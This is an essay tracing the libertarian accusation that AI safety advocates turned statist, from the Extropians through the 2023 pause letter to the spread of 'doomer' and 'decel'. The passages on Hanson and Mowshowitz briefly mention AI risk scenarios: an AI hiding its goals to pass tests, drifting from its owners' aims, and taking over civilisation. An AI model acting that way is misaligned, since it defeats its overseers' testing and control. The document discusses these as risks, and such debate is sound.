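# The techno-libertarian charge that AI safety advocates became statists and opponents of progress

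## Shared origins and the accusation

AI safety advocates work or campaign to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. They worry most about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what its future could have held. They disagree about how likely that is and how much regulation it calls for. Several of the field's founders came from a culture that loved technology and distrusted government. Since 2023, libertarians, venture capitalists and pro-progress writers, some of them former allies, have accused safety advocates of abandoning both attitudes and wanting governments, or even a world government, to control AI.

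Many of the accusers are techno-libertarians, who hold that technology and free markets improve life most when government stays out of the way. In the 1990s, many of the people they now accuse would have said much the same.

### The Extropians

Max More, a British graduate student of philosophy in Los Angeles, started the journal *Extropy* with a fellow student in 1988, and an email list followed in 1991. It attracted transhumanists, who wanted to use science to escape ageing, enlarge human intelligence and settle space. Most of them also wanted the state not to interfere. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) reported a poll from early that year in which 56% of respondents from the list called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Hughes wrote as a critic from the movement's democratic left, and a voluntary poll of one mailing list can't give exact proportions, but his own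 reading of the list's messages suggested the same political leaning.

The creed was more moderate than the people who read it. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, praised "spontaneous order", the order that arises from voluntary dealings without a planner, as prices do in a market. Extropians would take responsibility for the results of experiments they ran on themselves, and would resist anyone who used the state to impose judgements about the safety of those experiments. More scorned environmentalists for their doomsday predictions, but he also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies". His argument about safety concerned risks that people choose for themselves, so it left open the case in which one person's experiment endangers everybody else.

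Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later became one of the best-known writers on existential risk, pointed out that gap. More had told him that libertarianism did not define extropianism, although nobody could both uphold spontaneous order and want an all-powerful state. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (1997), Bostrom asked whether someone could still be an extropian while believing that only a worldwide dictatorship could stop a nanotechnology disaster from ending life on Earth. He was asking about a definition, not recommending a dictatorship, but the exchange anticipated the dispute of the 2020s in outline.

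That year Bostrom also organised the World Transhumanist Association, which made room for people who were not libertarians. Hughes recounts that its members declared it would be tragic if needless prohibitions blocked the benefits of technology, or if a disaster or war involving advanced technology wiped out intelligent life. Some of today's safety advocates descend from this less libertarian branch of transhumanism. Tabarrok (2023), in *A double feature on the Extropians*, went through the old list's archive and was repeatedly surprised by how much of the current argument about AI and existential risk its members had already had. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes More and other veterans of the list meeting online to debate AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

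Yudkowsky's record matters most here. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which set out to make sure that smarter-than-human machines would be friendly to people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) marked each available policy with a plus or a minus, and he gave regulation a minus. He thought Congress would enforce whatever a committee found plausible, and that the committee would understand the problem less well than the best researchers. He also did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would guarantee a safe machine.

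Yudkowsky also gave a minus to "relinquishment", which means deliberately leaving a technology undeveloped, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000. Joy repeatedly wrote that "we" must give these technologies up, and Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" existed. He argued that if most of the world's governments banned AI, computing power would keep getting cheaper until defiant states, then factions, then a lone hacker could build it. He challenged anyone who disagreed to start by getting the whole planet to relinquish nuclear weapons. He gave a plus to what he called selective support, which meant choosing which technology should come first and speeding it up.

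In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Yudkowsky still called himself a small-"l" libertarian and a minarchist, someone who believes in a minimal state. He based this on a factual belief that bright ideas for government action do more harm than good, by his estimate about 90% of the time. If such ideas usually worked, he would stop being a libertarian. By 2023 he was calling on governments to shut down large AI training runs everywhere.

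### Thiel's money and Hanson's arguments

Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, paid for a good part of the early work. In an interview at the institute's second Singularity Summit in 2007, published in Reason as *Technology Is at the Center*, he called himself "a rather staunch libertarian". He said he gave to the institute because its work might benefit everyone over decades and no market would pay for it. He rejected Joy's case for relinquishment, arguing that it could work only under "a totalitarian world-state" and that if decent people gave up a technology, worse people would develop it. He thought free countries should develop technology faster.

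None of this put him at odds with the institute he was funding, whose leading thinker had published the same objection to Joy six years earlier.

Karnofsky (2011), assessing the institute for the charity evaluator GiveWell, recorded rough figures from its staff that put its income over the past year at $500,000 to $700,000. Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation as a past donor with a total of $1,627,000. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism (EA), has given nearly ten times as much. EA is a movement for doing the most good by evidence and reasoning, and it became a large source of money and staff for AI safety. Thiel also spoke at the first EA summit in 2013, but the institute he had helped to sustain came to depend on other donors.

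The economist Robin Hanson was on the Extropian list in the 1990s. According to a post by Finney (1998), another member, Hanson reported that he and More both disputed how soon the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected a "Singularity", the arrival of minds beyond human understanding. In 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky started the blog *Overcoming Bias*. LessWrong, the forum where much of the thinking about AI risk took place, grew out of that blog.

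Two years later they used the blog to argue about whether a single AI could get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving itself. Yudkowsky thought it could. In *Fund UberTool?* (2008), Hanson asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering an odd business plan from a company working on tools that help to improve one another. He granted that such loops are real and contribute to growth, but said that they usually fade quickly and that no more than three in all of history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Hanson was disputing the forecast of danger on economic grounds, not arguing about the proper size of government, and he did so long before anyone in the circle was asking the state to act on that forecast.

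### Two libertarian tests

Libertarians rely mostly on two contrasts when they judge a proposal about AI. One is about who bears the burden of proof. Permissionless innovation lets anyone try a new technology until somebody shows that it does harm. The precautionary principle reverses the burden, so people should hold back from a risky activity until they can show that it is safe enough. For example, a company with a new delivery drone could start flying it immediately under the permissionless rule, and the city would step in if drones began to fall on pedestrians. The precautionary rule would keep the drones grounded until the company had shown that they were safe enough.

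Libertarians distrust precaution because the harm it does is hard to see. A drone that falls on somebody makes the news, but nobody counts the medicines that fail to reach patients in time. The permissionless rule is weak because it relies on learning from mistakes, which is impossible if nobody survives them. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay sympathetic to the accelerationists, associates the precautionary principle with AI safety and learning by doing with its opponents. That describes the 2020s fairly well, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky's position in 2001, when he thought that AI was dangerous and that trying to hold it back would make matters worse.

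The other contrast is in when the law intervenes. Under prior approval, an official must approve a product before it reaches anyone. Under liability, the maker sells without permission and pays for the damage if something goes wrong. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, whereas a ladder maker needs no such permission but can be sued if a rung snaps. Thiel drew a similar comparison in a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, transcribed as *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). He suggested that computing advanced for fifty years partly because it was so lightly regulated, and that an FDA for video games or AI would slow things down a great deal. He did allow that such regulators are effective at stopping things.

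Most libertarians prefer liability to regulation because it leaves the decision with the people who will pay if they get it wrong. But after extinction, no one would be left to sue or to collect damages. Even a much smaller catastrophe could cost more than the responsible company is worth, and a firm has little reason to fear damages beyond the point of bankruptcy. A libertarian who thinks the danger is real therefore has grounds, on libertarian principles, for making an exception. One who thinks it is imaginary has no such grounds and will see an AI licence as just another permit. This is a large part of why libertarians disagree, with some rejecting every AI-specific rule and others accepting a few.

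### Four claims in one accusation

People who make the accusation usually run several claims together. There are four, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- AI safety advocates changed sides, from distrusting the state to appealing to it.
- They want state control of AI.
- They oppose technological progress in general.
- Their remedy would do more harm than the danger.

To show that someone changed sides, a critic has to compare that person's earlier and later statements. This is easy with Yudkowsky, whose position on policy plainly changed from calling relinquishment impossible to demanding something very like it. It is harder to say whether he also gave up his principles. The libertarianism he described in 2011 rested on comparing the harm governments do by acting with the harm that follows if they don't. If inaction could lead to extinction, that comparison can favor government action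 even if governments are no more competent than before. But the size of the danger doesn't answer his older objection that no "we" exists to carry out a worldwide ban, and a critic can fairly ask what did. The charge is weak against Bostrom, who was already testing the limits of libertarian doctrine in 1997, and it doesn't apply to the many safety advocates who came to the subject later and were never libertarians.

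Whether AI safety advocates want state control can be judged from their proposals. The term could cover a duty to report accidents, a licence before release or a treaty banning a whole class of machine, and only some of these amount to prior approval. The best-known early document, the open letter of March 2023, asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months, and called for a government moratorium if they would not. The letter did ask for state power, but to impose a temporary halt, which is well short of a permanent regulator, let alone a world government.

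Only people's views on technologies other than AI can show whether they oppose progress in general. Someone who wants to stop AI but speed up nuclear power and the search for a dementia cure opposes AI, not progress in general. "Decel", a hostile name for anyone who wants AI slowed or regulated, blurs this distinction because it is short for "decelerationist" and suggests a wish to slow everything. The early record gives little support to the claim that AI safety advocates oppose progress. In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted friendly AI to arrive soon and before other powerful technologies, and he expected a public panic about technology to do damage.

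The claim about the remedy matters most for policy, and it doesn't depend on the others. Even if safety advocates have been consistent and love every other invention, a world authority strong enough to stop AI might be more dangerous than AI. Safety advocates could also be right about the law even if they had all switched sides. Judging this claim means estimating the chance of catastrophe without controls and the chance of tyranny or stagnation with them, and nobody can measure either well.

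### Who was an ally

Thiel's charge of betrayal makes sense because he was once on the same side. He gave the institute money when it had little. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports that by September 2025 he was telling a closed lecture that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite, someone like "Greta or Eliezer". His view of worldwide control, however, has hardly changed. He objected to a world-state in 2007, and in the Rogan conversation he said that global governance of computing power sounded even worse to him than the accelerationists' story about AI. He also admitted there that the AI industry was doing a bad job of persuading ordinary people that they would benefit, and that the safety side was winning the argument. His grievance is easy to understand, since he had backed people who wanted to steer a technology and the most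 prominent of them ended up wanting to stop it.

Hanson was an ally in a narrower sense. He shared a mailing list, a blog and a habit of argument with the people he criticises, but he doubted their central forecast about AI from early on. So if they have abandoned a view he shared with them, it is the old suspicion of government.

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023, has no comparable history with AI safety advocates. The New Atlantis places him among the prominent figures drawn to effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement begun in 2022 that wants AI developed as fast as possible and opposes AI safety regulation. He is not among MIRI's listed donors, but this is weak evidence because the list includes only those who gave $5,000 or more and agreed to be named. Even Silicon Valley's wider goodwill toward the field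 was once thin, and The New Atlantis compares it to a financier's support for the arts. Andreessen may be right that the remedy is worse than the danger, but he is arguing as an opponent, not as a former ally whom AI safety advocates betrayed.

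## Reactions to the 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer powerful new technologies away from large-scale disasters, published the open letter in March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported the letter's release on 29 March with more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner for his work on AI, and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI.

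The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and work on existing systems could continue. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested computing power as a possible threshold and said that very few developers would have to stop.

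The proposed pause was temporary, but the signatories also wanted lasting measures: dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, a certification system and liability for harm. They wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. This is the precautionary principle, and it troubled several critics more than the six-month pause did.

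### Yudkowsky's article and the nuclear question

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In an article TIME published on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause was better than nothing but far too little. He expected the first AI much smarter than people to kill everyone, and he thought learning to make such a machine safe could easily take thirty years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He proposed that states would shut the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

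If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that they were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, soon wrote on a blog that Yudkowsky wanted governments to "even be open to the use of nuclear weapons". Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said he wanted to threaten to "nuke countries" that would not stop. Both were wrong. Yudkowsky proposed a conventional strike and accepted the risk that the country attacked would retaliate with nuclear weapons. Thierer had been more careful in an essay he wrote with two colleagues that same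 week, which described airstrikes that might set off a nuclear exchange. Vice's headline was fairer than its story, since Yudkowsky had ranked extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war.

On 31 March Yudkowsky clarified that he still thought the taboo on using nuclear weapons first made sense. He meant that the coalition should strike a dangerous data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, and should announce this well in advance so that nobody miscalculated. He granted that most treaties bind only the states that sign them and that his proposal was extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

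The clarification corrects the misquotation, but Yudkowsky's actual proposal is still alarming. Bombing a nuclear-armed state that has broken no promise, and accepting that it may respond with nuclear weapons, is close to the most coercive threat a government can make. Some libertarians had called the proposal a plea for violence. Yudkowsky replied that all law rests on force, that he had openly stated what his proposal could require so that people could argue it was too much, and that lawful force is different from violence. This is a reasonable answer to someone who accepts police and taxes but objects to his bluntness. It is less convincing as a defense of an airstrike on a country that never accepted the law in question.

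In 2001 he had objected that no "we" exists to carry out a worldwide ban. In the clarification, he still did not believe that every country would sign, but he now thought that a coalition of nuclear powers could force the rest to comply. He did not expect that to happen either, and wrote that he expected everyone to die.

Other AI safety advocates were divided over Yudkowsky's proposal. One reader of the copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the effective altruists' forum took its call for pre-emptive strikes as a reason to get serious about rejecting "naive utilitarianism". Another effective altruist imagined the proposal in reverse, with China's president telling Washington to dismantle OpenAI within six months or see its data centres bombed, and put the chance that the United States would comply below 1%. It is hard to see why a nuclear-armed China or Russia would be more likely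 to comply.

### Existing law, foreign rivals and a pause that never ends

In *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Thierer, AEI's Brent Orrell and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution argued that the United States already had the law it needed. They said that civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls and industry-specific rules all apply to software, and that courts and agencies could develop new tools as actual problems arose. They also argued that a pause would delay benefits like those they had learned about at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors were using AI to catch strokes and cancers early.

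This is a good answer to some of the signatories' fears. If a bank's software discriminates or a device injures its users, the victims can complain and a court can act. But the signatories also asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and the laws on the list would do little about that because they mostly work after harm has occurred.

Orrell, Thierer and Meserole also argued that a halt would help China, and recalled that the Soviet Union had signed a treaty against biological weapons and then raced ahead with them. The example shows how a state can cheat when nobody can check. The signatories had asked for a verifiable pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it in a Chinese data centre. The institute replied that six months would be too short for others to catch up. That is plausible if the pause ends on time, but in the same set of answers the institute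 said the governance work it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

Despite its headline, Bloomberg Opinion's *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023) found little harm in a brief halt, but expected it to "evolve into a more generalized opposition to progress". It called the demand for confidence before development "a formula for outright stagnation", since nobody can be fully confident that a technology will have only good effects. Thierer quoted both judgements with approval. The editorial exaggerated a little, because the signatories had asked for manageable risks, not for none. But they had also said that new systems should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and nobody in 2023 knew how to show that about a large AI model.

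The economist Tyler Cowen asked what proof would be enough to let work start again. In his newspaper column *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) warned that politicians would polarise the issue and might extend the delay indefinitely. James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster growth, also feared an indefinite pause. In *No to the AI Pause*, Pethokoukis (2023) accepted that the signatories were sincere but thought that their precautionary reasoning would one day justify a permanent pause.

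Pethokoukis asked how the pandemic would have gone if somebody had paused mRNA vaccine research in the late 2010s, and whether a pause on atomic research in the 1930s might have prolonged the Pacific war into 1946. The vaccine example is a fair reminder that people die because of delays, but it is a weak guide to a technology whose own developers think it might kill everyone. The atomic example fits poorly with an argument for keeping the state out, because the American government built the bomb in secret and has tightly controlled the technology ever since.

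History doesn't settle whether pauses last. The institute cited the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on rules, and went back to work. Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about runaway AI in 2008, cited nuclear power, where he thought regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios had blocked most of the technology's potential for seventy years. The biologists at Asilomar had stopped voluntarily and had good reason to resume. The signatories' fallback, a moratorium imposed by governments, would look more like Hanson's case.

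### Failed prophecies and learning by trial and error

The day after the letter's release, Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, argued in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* (2023) that the signatories were demanding "nearly perfect foresight", that people are terrible at foresight, and that China was unlikely to join in. A few months later, in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023), he gave examples of bad forecasts. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave humanity odds of three to one against surviving the century because of nuclear war. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions to starve in the 1970s. A head of the Smithsonian Institution thought that three quarters of animal species would be extinct by 2000.

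The list of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust confident doomsayers, but it is less useful for estimating the danger from AI. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the failures prove less than they seem to. Russell may have been roughly right about the danger, and humanity may have been lucky. Bailey's earlier article also mentioned optimistic forecasts that failed, such as colonies on the Moon in the 1970s. If people predict the future badly in both directions, optimistic forecasts are also guesses.

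His better argument was that people learn by trial and error, and he praised OpenAI for releasing weaker models first so that it would never have just one chance to get things right. Yudkowsky had already answered this in his TIME article, where he argued that a first serious mistake with a machine far cleverer than people would leave nobody to learn from it. They disagreed about whether small failures would come before a fatal one and resemble it closely enough to be instructive.

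In *Debate*, Bailey took the side of regulating AI, but the regulation he had in mind would restrain governments that use it to recognise and track people.

Hanson (2023) had set out a more developed position in *AI Risk Again* a few weeks before the letter. He said that it was too early to learn much about controlling machines that nobody had yet built, just as a person in 1500 could have done little to prepare for the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century. He also attacked safety advocates' common calculation that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies a delay because the benefits will still arrive later. Hanson doubted that they would, because he had seen fear-driven regulation stop several promising technologies for good.

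*What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette in April 2023, argues that companies already test their systems closely because most mistakes hurt them and their customers. Where outsiders might suffer more than the company, the essay accepts extending liability and perhaps requiring insurance, which places it among the libertarian positions that allow some rules. Liability is no use against extinction, but the essay puts the chance of a sudden AI takeover at well under 1% because many unlikely things would have to happen together. A small project would have to find a way for its AI to improve itself far faster than anyone has managed before, the gains would have to extend to nearly every kind of task, and no rival could get hold of the method. The AI would also have to start pursuing goals of its own, those goals would have to drift far from what its owners wanted, and the owners'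 tests would have to miss it.

Hanson's steps are not independent, so their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. Six steps with a one-in-three chance each would all happen about once in 700 times if they were independent, but an AI that was very good at improving itself would probably become good at many other things too, and one with hidden goals would have a reason to behave well in tests. Some of his opponents' arguments also did not depend on a sudden takeover. Hanson himself thought that AIs might gradually come to own more of the world's wealth until humans were no longer running civilisation. He noted that many critics found this unacceptable even if the AIs had earned their position fairly, and he was plainly less troubled by it. This was a disagreement about what was worth protecting, which better forecasts would not have resolved.

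### Cowen's agnosticism and the replies

Cowen (2023) had made a more sweeping argument in a March essay that does not mention the letter. He wrote that nobody at the birth of printing foresaw its effects, from the scientific revolution to the wars of religion, and that nobody could foresee the effects of AI either. He therefore declined to answer the case for extinction risk point by point. "Radical agnosticism is the correct response", he wrote, and he considered every specific scenario, including extinction, a distant possibility. He also thought that long discussion makes people gloomier than they should be, because destruction is much easier to describe than a new order that works.

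He anticipated the objection that no one would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and replied that nobody had the option of staying on the ground. He argued that the long calm of American dominance and slow technical change was ending anyway, and that China would go ahead if America waited. He saw no hope of an international agreement. Since he expected upheaval either way, he thought people should at least get the benefits of AI. He supported research on making AI safe and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

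In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, criticized the argument that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what would happen. He also argued that listing a hundred possible outcomes, only one of which is death, does not make the chance of death 1%, because the person writing the list decides how finely to divide it. Alexander was inconsistent when he then wrote that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, since that figure also depends on how one divides the possibilities. He said little about Cowen's claim that standing still was impossible.

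Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger on AI, answered Cowen almost line by line. He agreed with Cowen about nearly everything else, and complained that America no longer routinely built houses and clean energy projects or tried new medicines. He argued that AI was different because every earlier invention was a tool that people controlled, whereas a machine that outthinks people would itself decide what happens next. He thought he could see the danger without predicting the details, because much more powerful things tend to take over from much less powerful ones, and most of the futures that such a machine might choose would have no place for people. He concluded that real agnosticism should make Cowen more worried.

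Mowshowitz's argument succeeds as a reply to Cowen's agnosticism. Cowen could call extinction a distant possibility only by treating it as one scenario among many, and Mowshowitz showed that a great many different scenarios could end in extinction. But he assumed that superior intelligence ends up in control, which is open to dispute. Hanson had given reasons to expect many competing AIs held in check by law and by one another. Mowshowitz had much less to offer on policy. He answered Cowen's claim that nobody could stay on the ground by saying that people should work on a safer plane, but he also admitted that he had no hope of preventing GPT-5 and that there might be no way out of the race with China.

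Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had debated Cowen in person at an Emergent Ventures conference, answered him in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* using Cowen's own themes of history and China. He accepted that America must win. But he expected advanced AI to be the most powerful weapon ever made, and he noted that many false alarms in the early Cold War had nearly launched nuclear missiles. A country that builds such a weapon needs to be sure the weapon will obey orders, he argued, and nobody yet knew how to ensure that with AI. He therefore thought that Cowen's premise, that change was coming anyway, did not justify simply going ahead. He proposed a crash programme of safety research, privately funded if necessary, and independent audits that the leading laboratories would accept voluntarily. He did not trust the regulators of the day to write the rules.

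This is the best of the replies because it grants Cowen nearly all his premises and still reaches a different conclusion. It is weaker where Aschenbrenner appeals to track records. He pointed out that Cowen had dismissed forecasts that powerful AI might come soon, and that the people who had got that right were now worried about control. They had earned a hearing, but foreseeing that bigger models would be more capable is different from knowing whether anyone can control them. Voluntary audits also depend on the goodwill of companies in a race that Aschenbrenner himself wanted America to win.

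He didn't want the pause either. He thought that laboratories would spend the six months preparing a bigger training run, and that fewer people would listen to safety advocates later if they raised the alarm over harmless models. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years and called that scary, but he still preferred private measures. His position counts against the claim that fear of AI proves a wish for state control.

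### What can be judged now

Cowen had predicted that merely announcing a voluntary pause would attract the attention of regulators and Congress. No pause followed the letter, but politicians got involved anyway. Reason's *Is It Time To Hit 'Pause' on Artificial Intelligence Research?* reports that by May the White House had summoned the heads of the leading AI companies to discuss regulation.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) observed that three years after the letter "humans are still around" and American unemployment was only 4.3%. These facts count against anyone who expected disaster from the next few models. Bailey and Aschenbrenner were right that GPT-4 was no threat to humanity, and a six-month halt in 2023 would have prevented no catastrophe in the years since. But these facts do not refute Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines much smarter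 than people and gave no date. The signatories gave no dates either, which makes their warnings hard to prove wrong, and critics can fairly hold that against them.

The worriers judged the pace of AI progress better than the sceptics did. Hanson wrote in April 2023 that AI had "a long way to go" before it would have a big economic impact. Quartz (2026) reported that by mid-2026 the AI company Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the contributions to its own code to its model Claude. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, recalled that AI safety people had advised him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that the advice had paid off well. According to the Cato Institute's *AI*, Cowen himself has signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

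The institute had guessed in 2023 that the laboratories would privately like a pause but feared their competitors. That now looks right about at least one of them, Anthropic, which wrote in June 2026 that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). Quartz reported that the company would not stop alone, because that would only change who was in the lead. Anthropic wanted several leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, each able to check on the others. By setting those conditions, it largely conceded what Bailey and Cowen had said about China. Whether China would have refused in 2023 is unknowable, since no Western government took up the proposal.

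The prediction that a pause would turn into general opposition to progress has not been directly tested, but there is some evidence about how such demands spread. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt data centre construction. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, objected that this amounts to pausing AI itself and gives politicians the power to ration it. The bill reaches much further than the 2023 letter, which would have left existing systems and most research alone. But its sponsors are left-wing politicians, and their bill is poor evidence of what the letter's signatories wanted.

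## How "decel" and "doomer" spread

Most of the pause letter's early critics argued at some length, but by the end of 2023 many people on their side were using the nicknames "decel" and "doomer" instead. "Doomer" is a usually hostile name for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe. It is much older than "decel", and people argued over the word in debates about oil long before anyone applied it to AI.

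### Doomers before AI

In the sixteenth century, a doomer could be someone who foretold misfortune. Merriam-Webster's entry for *doomer* quotes a play by Robert Greene in which the goddess Ate is a "doomer of bad-boding fates". The word now means an extreme pessimist, often one who thinks nothing can be done.

The word "doomer" is older than the internet cartoon of the same name. Barry Popik, who collects early uses of words and phrases, found it on a forum about peak oil, the point at which the world's oil output starts to fall for good. On 23 February 2005 a member asked others to rank the forum's best posters as optimists, moderates or doomers, and explained that for a doomer "its all over for the human race". Know Your Meme traces the cartoon Doomer to an anonymous post on the message board 4chan on 16 September 2018. He is 23, depressed and without hope of a better job, and belongs to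 a family of cartoons that includes the Zoomer, the Bloomer and the 30-year-old Boomer. The cartoon probably made the word better known and more mocking.

Members of the forum soon argued about the label. In March 2005 one of them rejected another's description of himself as a doomer, because nobody who thought all effort futile would have written a book and hundreds of posts. Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006) divided doomers into "fatalists", who gave up, and "powerdowners", who did not. The word already covered both a forecast and a response to it. Newspapers used it too. Bull (2009), in *Meet The Doomers*, relayed a Toronto Star report about two survivalists preparing for life after oil. Ten years later the word reached a wider public in arguments over an essay by the novelist Jonathan Franzen, who thought people should stop pretending they could prevent a climate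 catastrophe.

It is harder to say when people began using "doomer" in debates about AI, because much of the early use was on Twitter and in conversation, and there is no well-documented first example. People in the field already used "p(doom)" for their estimate of the probability that AI would destroy humanity, so "doomer" was a natural label. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, published "The AI Doomers' Playbook" on Techdirt on 14 April 2023, about two weeks after the pause letter. She would hardly have put the word in a headline if her readers had never seen it, so the usage must be somewhat older.

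### Where "decel" came from

"Decelerationist", the long form of "decel", is older than e/acc. Wiktionary quotes a 2014 book on the Occupy movement that used the word for followers of the economist E. F. Schumacher and others who wanted a slower, more local economy. Those decelerationists did object to the pace of economic life in general.

The e/acc movement appeared on Twitter in late May 2022, according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. Its best-known voice was "Beff Jezos", whom Forbes identified in late 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum-computing engineer. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, written under the name beff in July 2022, Verdon criticised "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match or surpass people at any task.) He also criticised the "anti-AGI factions" of effective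 altruism, but did not use the words "decel" or "doomer" in the post.

The short form probably caught on among his followers during the next fifteen months, though the evidence for that period is thin. An early press use came in October 2023, in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*. Its writer expected people to call him a "decel" for criticising the manifesto, even though he said he loved technologies such as indoor plumbing and his Nintendo Switch, so he had evidently seen the insult before. Wiktionary's earliest quotation for *decel* is from Slate on 20 November 2023. Slate wrote that e/acc posters had been sharing manifestos against effective altruists and their "fellow 'decels'" since the summer of 2022, but this was a journalist's summary in 2023 vocabulary and does not show that anyone used the word in 2022.

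The ending of "decel" probably helped the word spread. Wiktionary's entry for *-cel* describes a slang suffix used to form new words and clipped from "incel", the name for men who blame the world for their involuntary celibacy. "Decel" may simply be short for "decelerationist", but "safetycel", which also circulated in 2023, clearly uses the suffix, and anyone who knew the slang would have recognized the contempt in both words.

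### The OpenAI crisis

Both words spread quickly over one weekend. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in charge within days. Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* reports that eight hours after the firing a young entrepreneur posted that "this is the doomer terrorist opening salvo". Verdon wrote that nobody would ever trust doomers again. By the end of the weekend, Every's *Thinksgiving Is Upon Us* reported that people portrayed the affair as a fight between "accels" and "decels", while The Economist's *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) used "doomers and boomers".

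The explainers followed in December. Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023) attributed the story of a coup by effective altruist "decelerationists" to the more lurid accounts. Gulf Times' *Backlash to backlash* (2023) was less careful and presented the accelerationists' view of their opponents as a definition, stating that anyone "standing in the way of progress is a decel".

The story behind the name-calling, that the board fired Altman over existential risk, was at least partly wrong. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little role in the decision. According to this person, the directors mainly worried that Altman was gathering power and escaping their supervision. This is one anonymous source, probably sympathetic to the board, but employees had also accused Altman of dishonesty, and a board might fire a chief executive for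 that at any company. Altman has denied trying to manipulate the directors. Some directors did have ties to effective altruism, which made the story about existential risk easy to believe.

### "Technopanic" and after

Weiss-Blatt returned to the subject in May 2024 with *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, written with Adam Thierer, one of the pause letter's first critics, and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute. They took up the term "technopanic", which Thierer had defined in 2013 as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They granted that AI could do real harm and that many of AI's critics argued calmly, but they objected to "fear appeals and threat inflation", which they thought would frighten politicians into rules that block useful inventions.

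They listed four signs of the technopanic mentality:

- quasi-religious talk of godlike machines and the end times;
- constant allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings to stop the machines;
- calls for sweeping state intervention, perhaps including surveillance of research, military action or global government control;
- silence about the costs of all this.

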